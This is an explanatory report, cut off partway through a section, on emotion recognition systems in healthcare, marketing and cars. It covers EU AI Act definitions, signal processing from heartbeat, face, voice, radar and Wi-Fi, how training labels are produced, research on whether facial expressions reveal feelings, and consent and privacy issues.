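# Emotion recognition in healthcare, marketing and cars: privacy, consent and misuse

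## What emotion recognition systems are and where they are used

Emotion recognition is the use of software to infer what a person feels from measurements such as video of the face, the sound of the voice, pulse, skin moisture and the electrical activity of the brain. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s, and companies now sell them for use in clinics, market research, cars, shops, call centres and games.

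A patient being treated for anxiety may wear a wristband that records their pulse and their skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Software converts these readings into a stress score and shows it to the patient in a phone app. The patient may use the score to decide when to stop for a breathing exercise, and a therapist with access to it may ask what happened when it was high. The wristband's maker often keeps a copy of the data on its servers.

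A member of a market research panel watches a thirty-second advertisement at home with the webcam on. Software scores the viewer's face in each frame for smiles, frowns and raised eyebrows. The research firm averages the scores of many viewers into a curve that shows how reactions change during the advertisement. The advertiser, who normally receives the curve but not the recordings of faces, re-edits the scene where the curve drops. The viewer gets a small payment and never sees the result.

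In a car, an infrared camera near the steering wheel tracks the driver's eyelids and gaze. If the driver's eyes stay shut or off the road for too long, the car sounds a warning, and some cars slow down and stop by themselves. None of this requires sending data outside the car, although a connected car can transmit the record.

The European Commission's *Biometrics*, an official guide to part of the AI Act (the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence), gives examples similar to uses in healthcare, marketing and cars: a smartwatch that infers from voice and heart rate whether the wearer is sad, curious, happy or bored; a system that watches players to find out which parts of a game need work; and an in-car camera that detects when a driver is falling asleep. The Commission counts the watch and the game test as emotion recognition, but not the car camera. The guide lists the same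 inputs for the game test and the car camera (body posture, facial expressions, eye closures and gaze), but classifies them differently because the software draws different conclusions from those inputs.

### Words for feelings and for data

Psychologists have never agreed on a definition of emotion, but there is a working vocabulary. An emotion is a fairly short episode that is usually about something, such as fear of a dog or anger at the driver ahead. A mood lasts for hours or days and often has no particular object. Affect covers both, along with states such as stress. An affect inference is any conclusion about a person's affect that a system draws from other data about them.

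Engineers borrow schemes from psychology to represent emotions in a form a computer can output. *Toward Multimodal Emotion Recognition and Generation with Large Language Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the common ones. Some schemes sort emotions into categories. The best known has six (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and another has eight, with more pleasant states such as awe and contentment. Other schemes rate emotions on scales of valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to activated. Excitement and relaxation both have positive valence but differ widely in arousal. Fear and anger are harder to separate because both are unpleasant and activated. For such pairs, some researchers add a third scale, dominance, for how much in control the person feels.

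The choice of scheme matters because some signals fit more than one emotion. A fast pulse suggests high arousal, but it fits fright and delight about equally well, so a wristband that measures little else has a poor basis for choosing between those two labels.

Two terms describe the raw material. A biosignal is anything measurable that the body gives off, such as heartbeat, skin conductance or brain activity. Biometric data, in the AI Act, are personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics; the European Commission's *Article 3* page gives the full wording. Typing rhythm and gait are included. The words a person writes are not, so software that judges the mood of an email from its text alone falls outside the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system. (The EU's general data protection law uses a narrower definition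 of biometric data, tied to identifying a particular person.)

### Signal, expression and feeling

People who sell, buy and criticise these systems often run together three different operations.

Emotion recognition can involve three tasks. The first is measuring a signal, such as a heart rate of 92 beats per minute or eyelids that stayed closed for a second and a half. The measurement can be wrong because the strap was loose or the driver wore sunglasses, but a better instrument will reveal the error. The second is detecting an expression, such as raised corners of the mouth. No better instrument can check this, but two people who watch the same video will mostly agree on whether it shows a smile. The third is inferring a feeling, such as happiness, which neither the camera nor the observers can see. The closest thing to a check is to ask the person, who may not know exactly what they feel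 or may not want to say.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* use examples to show what counts as emotion recognition. A system that concludes from a frown, or from the lack of a smile, that an employee is unhappy with customers counts, but a broadcaster's tally of how often its newsreaders smile at the camera does not. Software that tracks where a student looks during an online exam does not count unless someone also uses it to detect anxiety.

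People can smile without being happy. EPIC's *Comments to Dutch DPA on Emotion Recognition Prohibition under EU AI Act* (2024) point out that people often look calm or amused when they are angry, to keep the peace. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, is a campaign group in Washington that wants emotion recognition banned everywhere, but this observation does not depend on its politics.

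In the advertisement test, the inference from expression to emotion is easy to miss because it can happen outside the software. A vendor can truthfully say that its product only detects smiles, but if the advertiser's chart has "enjoyment" on the vertical axis, somebody has inferred an emotion. The AI Act exempts the mere detection of an expression only as long as nobody uses it to identify or infer an emotion.

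Researchers also blur the distinction between expressed and felt emotion. *Multimodal Emotion Recognition with Large Language Models*, a May 2026 survey by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, describes facial expression recognition as inferring emotional states from facial expressions. In November, an overlapping team, Wu and colleagues, described the same task as identifying observable expressions and the affective attributes that go with them, and used "experienced affective state" only for work with physiological measurements. The later wording is more careful and fits how most training data are produced. In *AI-Based Emotion Recognition*, Latif, Ali and colleagues (2022) note that the labels on a photograph usually come from annotators who looked at it rather than from the person in it. A system trained on such labels learns to predict how observers would judge the photograph.

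### Why fatigue and pain fall outside

Recital 18 of the AI Act, in the text from the Council of the EU, lists happiness, sadness, anger, shame, contempt and amusement among its examples of emotions, but excludes "physical states, such as pain or fatigue". Its example of an excluded system is one that detects tiredness in professional pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. This is why the Commission does not consider a drowsiness camera an emotion recognition system.

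The recital does not explain the exclusion, but fatigue fits it well. Fatigue is a bodily condition with bodily causes, such as hours awake and time of day, and visible effects: eyelids droop, reactions slow, and the car drifts out of its lane. Engineers can check a fatigue detector against those effects, but they have nothing as reliable for checking a happiness detector. Pain fits less well because, although it usually has a bodily cause too, it is inherently unpleasant, and doctors still rely mainly on patients' own reports of its severity. The distinction is therefore partly a convention, and it is convenient for safety equipment.

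Stress is hard to classify as either a physical state or an emotion. The word can mean a bodily reaction (raised pulse, sweating, hormones) or the feeling of being overwhelmed, and products that report "stress" seldom specify which. The Commission's guidelines treat a workplace device that measures anxiety from stress levels as inferring an emotion. A legal commentary, Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, calls defining these systems "not entirely straightforward", which seems fair. Latif and colleagues describe in-car systems that monitor stress as well as fatigue and attention, so a change of software could determine whether a camera counts as an emotion recognition system.

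### From basic emotions to general-purpose models

The idea that a face displays a nameable feeling comes mainly from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. From the late 1960s, he showed photographs of posed faces to people in several countries, including villagers in New Guinea who had seen little Western media, and argued that a handful of basic emotions have the same expressions everywhere. Other psychologists still dispute this. In 1978, Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen published a manual that breaks facial movement into numbered muscle actions, which trained people then coded by hand from film. The short list of emotions and the catalogue of movements both suited the needs of programmers.

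Emotion recognition products in healthcare, marketing and cars share some of their origins. The field of affective computing takes its name from *Affective Computing* (1997), a book by Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which argued for machines that recognise and respond to emotion. One early medical aim was to help autistic people read other people's faces. But Affectiva, which Picard and Rana el Kaliouby founded in 2009, built much of its business on scoring webcam viewers' reactions to advertisements. Smart Eye, a Swedish maker of driver monitoring systems, bought the company in 2021. Picard also co-founded Empatica, which makes medical wristbands that measure skin conductance.

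Wu and colleagues distinguish three generations of emotion recognition methods. In the oldest systems, engineers chose the features, such as the distance between brow and eye, and a fairly simple program mapped them to a category. Deep learning, in which a neural network finds its own features in large sets of examples, improved results, but each system could still perform only the task it was trained for, such as sorting faces into six categories.

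General-purpose models, the kind behind today's chatbots, take in text, images, sound and video and can produce whatever output the user asks for, such as a label, a valence score, or a paragraph on why the woman in a clip seems hurt. Zhang and colleagues reported a consensus that, without special training or examples, these models often do worse on emotion than on other tasks that combine image, sound and text. However, the studies behind that judgement date from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Wu and colleagues find that, with suitable prompting or adaptation, general-purpose models compete with specialised systems.

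Adding emotion recognition to a product now takes little effort. Google Cloud's developer manual *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes a feature called Affective Dialog, which makes the model try to respond to the user's tone of voice and emotional expression. Developers switch it on by setting one value to "true". A product can therefore react to users' feelings without anyone having bought a dedicated emotion recognition system, and the effect may show only in how it replies.

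Emotion recognition is also used well beyond medicine, advertising and driving. Call centres analyse customers' voices and pass angry callers to a human agent. Latif and colleagues describe sensors at shop entrances, in aisles and at checkouts that register shoppers' reactions to prices and packaging. The Commission's examples include cameras that screen a concert crowd for aggression and police body cameras that flag an "aggressive posture". Employers and schools have used such systems to track the mood of staff or the attention of pupils, but the EU now forbids emotion inference in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons.

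### Accuracy, agreement and what happens afterwards

Three separate questions apply wherever a system infers a person's emotions: whether the inference is correct, whether the person agreed to it, and where it goes afterwards. An accurate stress score can still reach an employer who should not have it, and a viewer can agree to an advertisement test that measures nothing of value. EPIC argues that harm to privacy and autonomy exists whether or not the product works, which seems correct because a false label can be kept and shared as easily as a true one.

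The last of the three is about what lawyers call secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one it was obtained for. For example, a log of bad nights that helps a therapist would also interest an insurer. Several parties may be able to pass it on. Under the AI Act, the provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it. In data protection law, the data subject is the person whose data they process. In the advertisement test, the provider would be the software maker, the deployer the research firm and the data subject the viewer.

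The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must be able to withdraw it.

Consent is freely given when the person can refuse without losing something that matters. A patient who believes that treatment depends on wearing the wristband has not really chosen to wear it, and EPIC makes the same point about pupils who can avoid a classroom system only by changing schools. Consent is specific when it covers only a stated purpose, so someone who agrees to an advertisement test has not agreed to let the firm train its next product on the recording. Informed consent requires the person to know who will process which data and why. For emotion recognition, that ought to include what the software will infer, since a viewer told only "we use your camera" would not know that the software scores disgust. Unambiguous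 consent requires a clear act, so silence and a pre-ticked box do not count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal stops further processing based on that consent but does not make the earlier processing unlawful.

Notice is much weaker than consent. The AI Act defines "informed consent" only for people who take part in real-world tests of AI systems. In everyday use, it requires deployers to inform people. According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, a law firm's summary of Commission guidelines, they must do so by the first exposure at the latest, for example with a pop-up before a game starts or a sign where cameras capture faces. A customer who walks past such a sign knows about the camera but hasn't consented to it. Consent is also not the only lawful ground for processing personal data. For example, EU rules require drowsiness warnings in new cars regardless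 of the driver's preference.

Inference makes informed consent especially difficult. Latif and colleagues warn that these systems can, without a person's knowledge, infer facts about health, thoughts or feelings that the person would rather not share. A patient who agrees to wear the wristband consents once, in advance, to conclusions that nobody has drawn yet, and cannot decide what to reveal answer by answer as with a mood questionnaire.

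## How a face, voice or heartbeat becomes an emotion label

Most emotion recognition systems work in five stages. A sensor records a signal, software cleans it and then reduces it to a few numbers called features, a trained model takes in the features, and the model outputs a label such as "stress". *Synheart Emotion* (Ademtew and Goytom, 2025) describes a smartwatch system that is simple enough to follow from end to end.

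The sensor is a photoplethysmograph (PPG), which most smartwatches have on the back. It shines light into the skin and measures how much returns. Every heartbeat pushes extra blood into the vessels of the wrist, and the blood absorbs light, so the reading dips. The watch takes 64 readings a second. A filter then removes slow drift (changes below 0.5 cycles per second) and high-frequency noise (changes above 8). Software finds the peak of each pulse, measures the time between peaks, and discards any interval shorter than 300 or longer than 2,000 milliseconds, which would mean a heart rate above 200 or below 30 beats per minute.

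The software calculates five features from each two-minute stretch: the average heart rate, the average interval between beats, and three measures of how much that interval varies. The model consists of 200 decision trees, each a chain of yes-or-no tests on the features, and their combined vote determines one of three labels: baseline, stress or amusement. Ademtew and Goytom chose these labels before anyone put the watch on, so the model would assign one of them even to someone at a funeral.

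### What the sensors pick up

Every sensor responds to some physical quantity, and emotion is only one of the things that can change it.

| Signal | What the sensor measures | What changes it besides emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Facial movement | Positions of points on the face in video | Talking, chewing, bright sun, concentration, politeness |
| Voice pitch | How fast the vocal folds vibrate | Age, sex, a cold, asking a question |
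| Voice energy | Strength of the sound at the microphone | Distance from the microphone, background noise |
| PPG | Light returning from skin as blood pulses through it | Exercise, heat, caffeine, fever, a loose strap |
| Skin conductance | How easily a weak current passes through the skin | Heat, humidity, exercise, some medicines |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Tiny voltages on the scalp | Blinking, a clenched jaw, drowsiness, caffeine |

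For faces, the usual features are action units, the numbered muscle movements in Ekman and Friesen's manual. Software finds the face, marks points such as the corners of the mouth, and estimates which muscles have moved and how strongly. In *Occlusion-Robust Multimodal Emotion Recognition in VR*, Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud and colleagues (2026) match action units to the emotions in which they often appear. Action unit 12, which pulls up the corners of the lips, goes with happiness. Action unit 4, which lowers the brow, goes with anger, sadness and fear, but people also lower their brows to read small print. The software also needs a view of the whole face. When a virtual-reality headset covered the eyes and forehead, a standard face-analysis program chose the correct label out of seven about 16% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

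Voice software cuts a recording into slices of a few hundredths of a second and measures the pitch and energy of each one. Pitch is the number of times per second that the vocal folds open and close, and energy is the strength of the sound wave. Programs also measure features such as speaking rate, pauses and the balance of high and low frequencies. Both anger and delight tend to raise pitch and energy. Energy also depends heavily on the recording setup. In open air, doubling the microphone's distance from the mouth cuts the recorded energy to about a quarter.

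Two electrodes measure skin conductance by passing a weak current through the skin. Sweat conducts electricity, and the nerves that prepare the body for action also drive the sweat glands, so conductance rises a second or more after a fright. Because it rises in much the same way after very good news, it is a fairly direct measure of arousal but a very poor measure of valence, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is.

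EEG electrodes on the scalp pick up voltages of a few millionths of a volt, produced when large groups of brain cells are active together. Software usually splits the signal into frequency bands, such as alpha (roughly 8 to 13 cycles per second, stronger when a person rests with closed eyes) and beta (roughly 13 to 30), and uses the power in each band as a feature. In newer systems, a neural network learns the features instead. In *See the Emotion*, Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network both to predict an emotion label from EEG and to draw the wearer's facial expression as a simple emoji. The electrodes also pick up voltages from facial muscles, often larger than those from the brain, so a network trained to draw faces from EEG may depend partly on muscle activity.

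### A worked example: four heartbeat intervals

Suppose that a PPG sensor measures four successive intervals between beats: 800, 820, 790 and 830 milliseconds. The average is 810, which corresponds to a heart rate of 74 beats a minute. Many systems also calculate RMSSD, the root mean square of successive differences. The differences between neighbouring intervals are 20, −30 and 40 milliseconds. Squaring them, averaging the squares and taking the square root gives:

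RMSSD = √((20² + 30² + 40²) / 3) = √(2,900 / 3) ≈ 31 milliseconds

*An Overview of Heart Rate Variability Metrics and Norms* (Shaffer and Ginsberg, 2017) explains that two sets of nerves adjust the heart. Parasympathetic nerves, which dominate at rest, act in less than a second, while sympathetic nerves, which prepare the body for effort, take more than five seconds. Changes from one beat to the next are mostly too quick for the sympathetic nerves, so RMSSD mainly reflects the parasympathetic ones, in particular the vagus nerve. Much of the variation follows breathing, because the heart speeds up when a person breathes in and slows when they breathe out.

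The formula uses only the times between beats, so a result of 31 milliseconds doesn't indicate sadness, fear or any other feeling. Even as a physical measure, it has to be read in context. Researchers conventionally record for at least five minutes. Some have proposed recordings as short as ten seconds, but Shaffer and Ginsberg call these controversial substitutes, and four beats are enough only to illustrate the calculation. Normal values also depend on age and sex. *Inter-day reliability of heart rate complexity and variability metrics* reports that RMSSD fell significantly with age in healthy, highly active adults, so the same reading might be ordinary for a woman of sixty and low for a younger woman.

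Laboratories try to limit other influences on the heartbeat. For *Exponential model for analysis of heart rate responses and autonomic cardiac modulation*, researchers tested volunteers in the morning, in a room at 22 to 24°C, after a light meal and a full day without caffeine, alcohol or exercise. A person wearing a smartwatch at work is unlikely to meet all these conditions, and caffeine alone can affect the readings. In *Caffeine affects autonomic control of heart rate and blood pressure recovery*, a measure of heart rate variability rose as volunteers lay resting after exercise if they had taken a placebo, but not if they had taken caffeine. Breathing also affects the heartbeat, and abstaining from caffeine, alcohol and exercise doesn't remove that effect. In *Considerations in the assessment of heart rate variability in biobehavioral research*, Quintana and Heathers (2014) point out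 that social and emotional situations change how people breathe, so a change in the heartbeat during an emotion experiment may only reflect a change in breathing.

RMSSD is also very sensitive to timing errors. If the software places the third of the five beats in the example 50 milliseconds too late, the intervals become 800, 870, 740 and 830. The average is still 810 and the heart rate still 74, but RMSSD rises from 31 to about 100. Ademtew and Goytom write that RMSSD decreases under stress, which is the usual view, but in their wrist recordings its median was 397 milliseconds under stress and 288 at baseline. Both values are several times what healthy adults normally show at rest, and timing errors probably contributed to these results. Ademtew and Goytom attribute the reversal to differences between people and to wrist movement.

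### Reading a pulse from ordinary video

A camera can do the work of a PPG sensor without touching anyone, because the colour of the face changes very slightly with each heartbeat. *Mobile Imaging Solutions for Medical Diagnosis* (2026) traces the idea, known as remote PPG, to a 2008 paper. The classical version takes four steps, here with the settings of Mishra (2026), in *SAMA*:

1. **Average the skin colour.** In each frame, software picks out the skin of the face and averages its red, green and blue values. The pulse is far too faint to see in one pixel, but averaging thousands of pixels cancels most of the camera's noise.
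2. **Combine the colours to suppress movement.** If the person turns towards a window, red and green brighten by about the same proportion. Blood, however, absorbs green light much more strongly than red. Suppose that the turn brightens both colours by 2%, while a heartbeat darkens green by 0.5% and red by 0.1%. Subtracting red from green removes the turn and leaves a pulse of 0.4%. Working methods use weighted mixtures of all three colours.
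3. **Filter.** The software keeps only changes between 0.7 and 3 cycles per second, which covers heart rates from 42 to 180.
4. **Find the peak.** It calculates how strong the signal is at each frequency and takes the strongest. A peak at 1.2 cycles per second (1.2 hertz) means 1.2 × 60 = 72 beats a minute.

Mishra compared seven methods on 218 recordings from five public datasets, and the results show how much the second step contributes. The average error was 12.1 beats a minute with the green channel alone, 5.1 with POS (an established way of mixing the three colours) and 4.4 with Mishra's own method, SAMA. SAMA needs no training data and adds the assumptions that a real heart rate changes gradually and that a rhythm also found in the background or in head movement is probably not a pulse. A filter cannot tell head movement from a pulse when someone nods 72 times a minute, because that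 rate is well within the permitted range.

These averages don't show how much larger the error is in bad conditions than in good ones. SAMA's error was between 1 and 2 beats a minute on two datasets filmed with webcams and machine-vision cameras. It was 8.4 on handheld phone clips of heart patients and 8.5 on phone video with varied light and movement, although the last figure comes from only two people. Mishra reduced the average error from 4.1 to 2.3 beats by withholding the least confident fifth of the ten-second readings.

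The largest test of remote PPG so far comes from Google. Liao, Di Achille and colleagues (2026), in *Passive heart-rate monitoring during smartphone use in everyday life*, built a system that films the user's face for eight seconds at a time after the phone unlocks and estimates heart rate with a neural network. They tested it on 162,546 videos from 211 people, in a laboratory and during ordinary phone use. Compared with an electrocardiogram, the average error stayed below 10% in each of three skin-tone groups. Teasley and Poh (2026), in *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera*, report average errors in everyday use of 5.0% for light skin, 5.1% for medium and 7.8% for dark, and trace some of the worst errors to people talking or moving their heads.

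Those percentages cover only the clips in which the software was confident enough to give a reading. The preprint of *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025) reports that it gave one for 58% of clips from people with the lightest skin, 45% from the middle group and 25% from those with the darkest. Melanin absorbs light, so less of the light that returns to the camera carries the pulse. The gap may be tolerable for a daily resting heart rate, because participants supplied about 230 clips a day and a quarter of those is still plenty. A thirty-second advertisement test has no such surplus of clips, so it would either lose many of its dark-skinned viewers or have to accept poor readings from them.

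Poor lighting can also cause errors when software reads a heartbeat from face video. In *Feasibility Assessment of Smartphone Camera–Based Atrial Fibrillation Detection Compared With Portable Electrocardiogram*, Patel (2026) compared a face-video app with a portable electrocardiogram in a single patient with an irregular heartbeat. The two agreed in 94.7% of recordings with good signal quality but in only 75% of those with poor signal quality, and Patel links one false alarm to bad lighting.

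Remote PPG can be used to measure someone's pulse without their knowledge. Anyone with a clear enough video of a face, whether from a call, an interview or a webcam test, can try to extract a pulse from it later. The person in the video doesn't have to wear or switch on anything.

Footage collected to measure one thing can also be used to infer another. In *Smartphone monitoring of smiling as a behavioral proxy of well-being*, Poh, Liao and colleagues (2025) scored 405,448 clips for smiles that Google had collected to measure heart rate. The 233 participants had agreed to general research and development and had approved each clip before upload, but nobody had told them that researchers would analyse their expressions. Poh and colleagues count this as a strength, since people may smile differently if they know their smiles are being studied. This is sound reasoning about measurement, but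 it also means the method works best on people who don't know about it.

### Radar and Wi-Fi

Radar and Wi-Fi sensing can work without a camera's view of the person because they detect the movement of the chest, which rises and falls with each breath and moves slightly with each heartbeat. A radar sensor sends out radio waves and measures tiny shifts in the echo. Because breathing moves the chest much further than the heartbeat does, the software first removes the breathing rhythm and its multiples, then looks for a peak in the range of the human pulse, as in remote PPG.

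Mura, Scazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-Offs in FMCW Radar-Based Respiration and Heart Rate Variability*, tested a cheap radar chip on one man sitting still in an office chair. At the best distance, about 70 centimetres, the heart rate was off by 3.2 beats a minute on average. Variability measures were off by 15 to 30% or more. As the worked example shows, errors in the timing of single beats largely cancel in an average heart rate but add up in RMSSD, a measure of variability. A hidden radar of this quality might reveal that a seated person's heart was beating at 95 rather than 70 beats a minute, but it would give a poor estimate of the variability that many stress detectors use.

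Reported results for Wi-Fi are better. When a person sits between a transmitter and a receiver, each chest movement slightly changes the signal's strength. In *PulseFi*, Kocheta, Bhatia and Obraczka (2025) used a small neural network on hobbyist hardware to estimate heart rate from these changes. With seven people in a library room, at distances of one to three metres, the average error was about 0.5 beats a minute. On a larger dataset of 118 people, it was as low as 0.17, which is smaller than the error one would expect in the smartwatch readings used as the correct answers. Kocheta and colleagues shuffled their data before training and do not report keeping the test participants out of the training set. Neighbouring stretches of signal overlapped almost entirely, so the test may have included near-copies of the training examples. The error for a new person in another room could be much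 larger.

Everyone in these tests sat, stood or lay in the same room as the equipment, although Wi-Fi passes through walls. Neither the radar study nor the Wi-Fi study tried to infer an emotion. Still, the equipment is cheap and invisible, and it can detect more than heart rate. *Breath as a biomarker* (2025), a survey of respiratory monitoring, describes a smart speaker that measured heart rate with sound waves to within 0.75 beats a minute, and a Wi-Fi system that identified who was present from their breathing about 86% of the time. A household sensor might therefore link a reading to a particular person without an image of their face.

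### Where the labels come from

A model learns to output "fear" from recordings that somebody has already labelled "fear". Training adjusts the model to match those labels as closely as possible, so what it detects depends on how the labels were produced. Developers ask the people recorded what they felt, ask observers to judge, or use the emotion that an actor was told to perform or that a staged situation was meant to provoke.

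Asking people what they felt comes closest to the feeling itself, but it interrupts them, relies on memory, and often yields a single rating for several minutes in which the feeling came and went. People also use rating scales differently, so one person's 7 for anxiety may be another's 4. A model trained on self-reports learns to predict what people will report. This is useful to a therapist who would otherwise ask the same question, but the model cannot detect feelings that people consistently leave out.

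Labels from observers are easier to collect, because observers can label recordings of people they have never met. For Google's smile detector, three raters looked at each of 130,451 training images, and the model agreed with human raters on 90.8% of test images. Raters can see a smile, but they have to guess whether the person is happy, so a model trained on their "happy" labels would learn only to predict those guesses.

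When people perform emotions for a dataset, the label is the emotion they were told to show. Nierula and colleagues showed 20 volunteers a word such as "angry" for two seconds, while they were meant to summon up the emotion, and then a photograph of an angry face for six seconds, while they expressed it. Models trained on such data learn what people do when asked to look angry. Nierula and colleagues point to a more extreme case, a database recorded with the game EmojiHeroVR. Its players first practised how best to make each expression and then heard a rewarding tone whenever the system detected the right one. The resulting faces show what the software could already recognise, so a new model that does well on them has mostly learned to match the old one's output.

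Staged situations produce more natural reactions, but the label then describes the situation rather than what the person felt. Ademtew and Goytom's smartwatch system used data from WESAD, a public dataset in which volunteers watched funny clips for "amusement" and gave a speech and did mental arithmetic in front of a panel for "stress". Somebody who enjoys public speaking still gets the label "stress". Speaking also changes breathing, and people tend to move their hands when they talk. A model could separate the two conditions quite well by detecting speech and wrist movement, and it would then report stress whenever the wearer told a lively story. The reversed RMSSD values in those recordings make this a real possibility. Researchers could check for it by adding a condition in which people talk calmly.

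The time span a label covers also matters. MMER, one of the datasets Hu and colleagues used, gives each 20- to 30-second clip a single label of positive, negative or mixed. A model can't learn from those labels when a viewer's mood changed within a clip, which an advertiser would want to know.

### Emotion from general-purpose models

The general-purpose models described in the first section can skip most of this pipeline. They cut an image into patches and a sound recording into short slices, then convert each piece into a list of numbers in the same form they use for words. They process these pieces together with the user's question and write an answer word by word. The answer can be as specific as "relieved but embarrassed", even though nobody trained the model on a dataset with that label.

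The model can do this because its training material contains many descriptions of people's emotions. Captions mention furious managers and nervous brides, novels describe how a frightened person speaks, and viewers comment on what they think an actor is feeling. Developers then refine the model using answers that human raters prefer. Its emotion words therefore still come mainly from observers, as they do in a labelled dataset, but these observers were labelling emotions less deliberately and were sometimes describing fictional people.

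The main advantage of a general-purpose model is that it can use context. If a bride cries during a speech, a purpose-built classifier usually receives only her cropped face, where tears suggest sadness. A general-purpose model can also process her wedding dress and the words of the speech. Its main weakness is that it will usually produce whatever rating the prompt requests, such as an anger score from 1 to 10 for a man who is squinting at the sun. The developer of a purpose-built system chooses the labels and can test each one. With a general-purpose model, whoever writes the prompt chooses them, and can add "jealousy" or "disloyalty" in a few seconds without testing anything.

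General-purpose models are less suited to reading a pulse directly from video. Many receive only a sample of the frames, and one frame per second is too slow to capture a rhythm of 1.2 beats per second. But a model that can write and run programs could apply the four steps of remote PPG to the full recording, since Mishra's method needs no training and runs in real time on an ordinary processor. A user can also paste in a table of heart rates from a smartwatch and ask when the wearer was upset. The model may then consider the time of day or a calendar entry, which a small classifier cannot do, but a heart rate of 110 at noon could still be caused by either an argument or climbing stairs.

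## How accurate emotion inferences are

An emotion label is accurate if the person is in the state it names. Since nobody else can observe that state, researchers check labels against self-reports, observers' judgements, and acted or staged emotions, which are the same substitutes that supply the training data. A system can match one of these well and another badly, and many disagreements about accuracy are about which one should be the standard.

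### The 2019 review of facial movements

The main scientific dispute is about faces. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed research on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise to determine whether each emotion has a typical facial configuration, such as a scowl for anger, that is dependable enough for someone to infer the emotion from the face.

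They judged the evidence mainly by reliability and specificity. A scowl is a reliable sign of anger if people usually scowl when they are angry. It is a specific sign if people rarely scowl when they are confused, concentrating or otherwise not angry. By a convention in the field, rates of 70 to 90% count as strong evidence, 40 to 69% as moderate and 20 to 39% as weak.

In a pooled analysis of 76 studies with 4,487 participants, people made the expected face in an average of 22% of emotional episodes, ranging from 11 to 35% depending on the emotion. The correlation between the strength of the expression and another measure of the emotion, such as the person's own report, was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So people scowl in anger more often than chance would predict, but most of the time they do something else.

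Barrett and colleagues could not give an overall figure for specificity because most studies do not report how often the same face appears without the emotion, but the examples they found are discouraging. People can deliberately produce a smile that wrinkles the corners of the eyes when they are not happy, though many psychologists took this smile as a sign of genuine happiness. Two studies looked for it in judo fighters who had just won a match and were presumably happy. Only 8 of 55 winners smiled this way in one study and 25 of 119 in the other. Interacting with an audience predicted the smile better than the fighters' self-reported happiness did.

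People asked to pose an emotion produce the expected face much more consistently than people who feel it, which matters for software trained on posed faces. Skilled actors seem less uniform. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* describes photographs in which actors portrayed the same emotion with different facial expressions. According to Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, similar poses did not reliably correspond to one emotion either.

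There is little evidence from other cultures. Barrett and colleagues found no study that measured how people in small, remote societies move their faces during real emotions. There is some evidence on how they interpret faces. When Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea looked at photographs Ekman had taken elsewhere in the country, they chose the emotions he had assigned to the faces no more often than chance. They tended to interpret the wide-eyed, gasping "fear" face as a threat.

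Bodily signals are no more reliable as signs of particular emotions. When people are angry, their skin conductance can rise, fall or stay the same. Statistical summaries of hundreds of experiments found no set of bodily changes that reliably goes with any one emotion.

Barrett and colleagues think that a scowl can be one expression of anger among others, and that its meaning depends heavily on context.

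### The replies

Durán and Fernández-Dols, who had carried out the earlier pooled analysis, published a new one, *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, in 2021. On average, the full expected expression accompanied the emotion 13% of the time, or 23% when they included partial expressions. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and the intensity of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably occur with their predicted faces.

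*Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a published comment, draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. It notes that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology, and larger than 76% of the pooled effects reported in personality and social psychology. It also argues that Durán and Fernández-Dols left some relevant studies out of their main analyses, including those that compare the same person at different moments, and that the association would have been larger with them.

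Both conclusions are defensible because "reliably" means something different in each. A correlation of 0.30 is good evidence that emotions affect faces, but it accounts for only about 9% of the variation (0.30² = 0.09), so it is a poor basis for inferring what a particular patient feels. A company that sells readings of individuals needs a much stronger association than a psychologist who wants to show that a link exists.

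Another reply is that six emotions are too few. *Mapping the Passions*, a 2019 article by other emotion researchers, argues that testing the six-emotion model does not test what faces can reveal in general. On this view, researchers should map many more emotions, including blends, and study the face together with voice, posture and context.

Cowen and Keltner (2020), in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, used neural networks to look for 16 types of facial expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type had its own pattern of association with contexts such as weddings and sporting competitions, and 70% of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. This is strong evidence that people tend to make certain faces in certain contexts, but the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt.

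For *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures*, Brooks, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked 5,833 people in six countries to photograph themselves imitating faces from a set of 4,659 images and to rate what each face expressed, using 48 terms. A neural network trained on these photographs and ratings distinguished 28 kinds of expression, 21 of them with strong evidence of being universal. This is well over six categories and suggests that people in very different places interpret many faces alike. Brooks and colleagues say they studied what faces convey to others, not what the person making the face feels.

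### One face and the average of many

*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (Cowen, Brooks and colleagues, 2024) tested the link between faces and feelings more directly. Participants watched short videos of births, funerals, practical jokes and landscapes, filmed their reactions by webcam, and chose from 34 emotions to describe how they felt. The researchers used the faces in 45,231 reactions to 2,185 videos to predict the reported feelings.

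Predictions of how viewers felt on average, made from a single person's face, correlated with viewers' actual reports at 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan. Averaging faces over many viewers and correcting for the limited number of viewers raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80, respectively.

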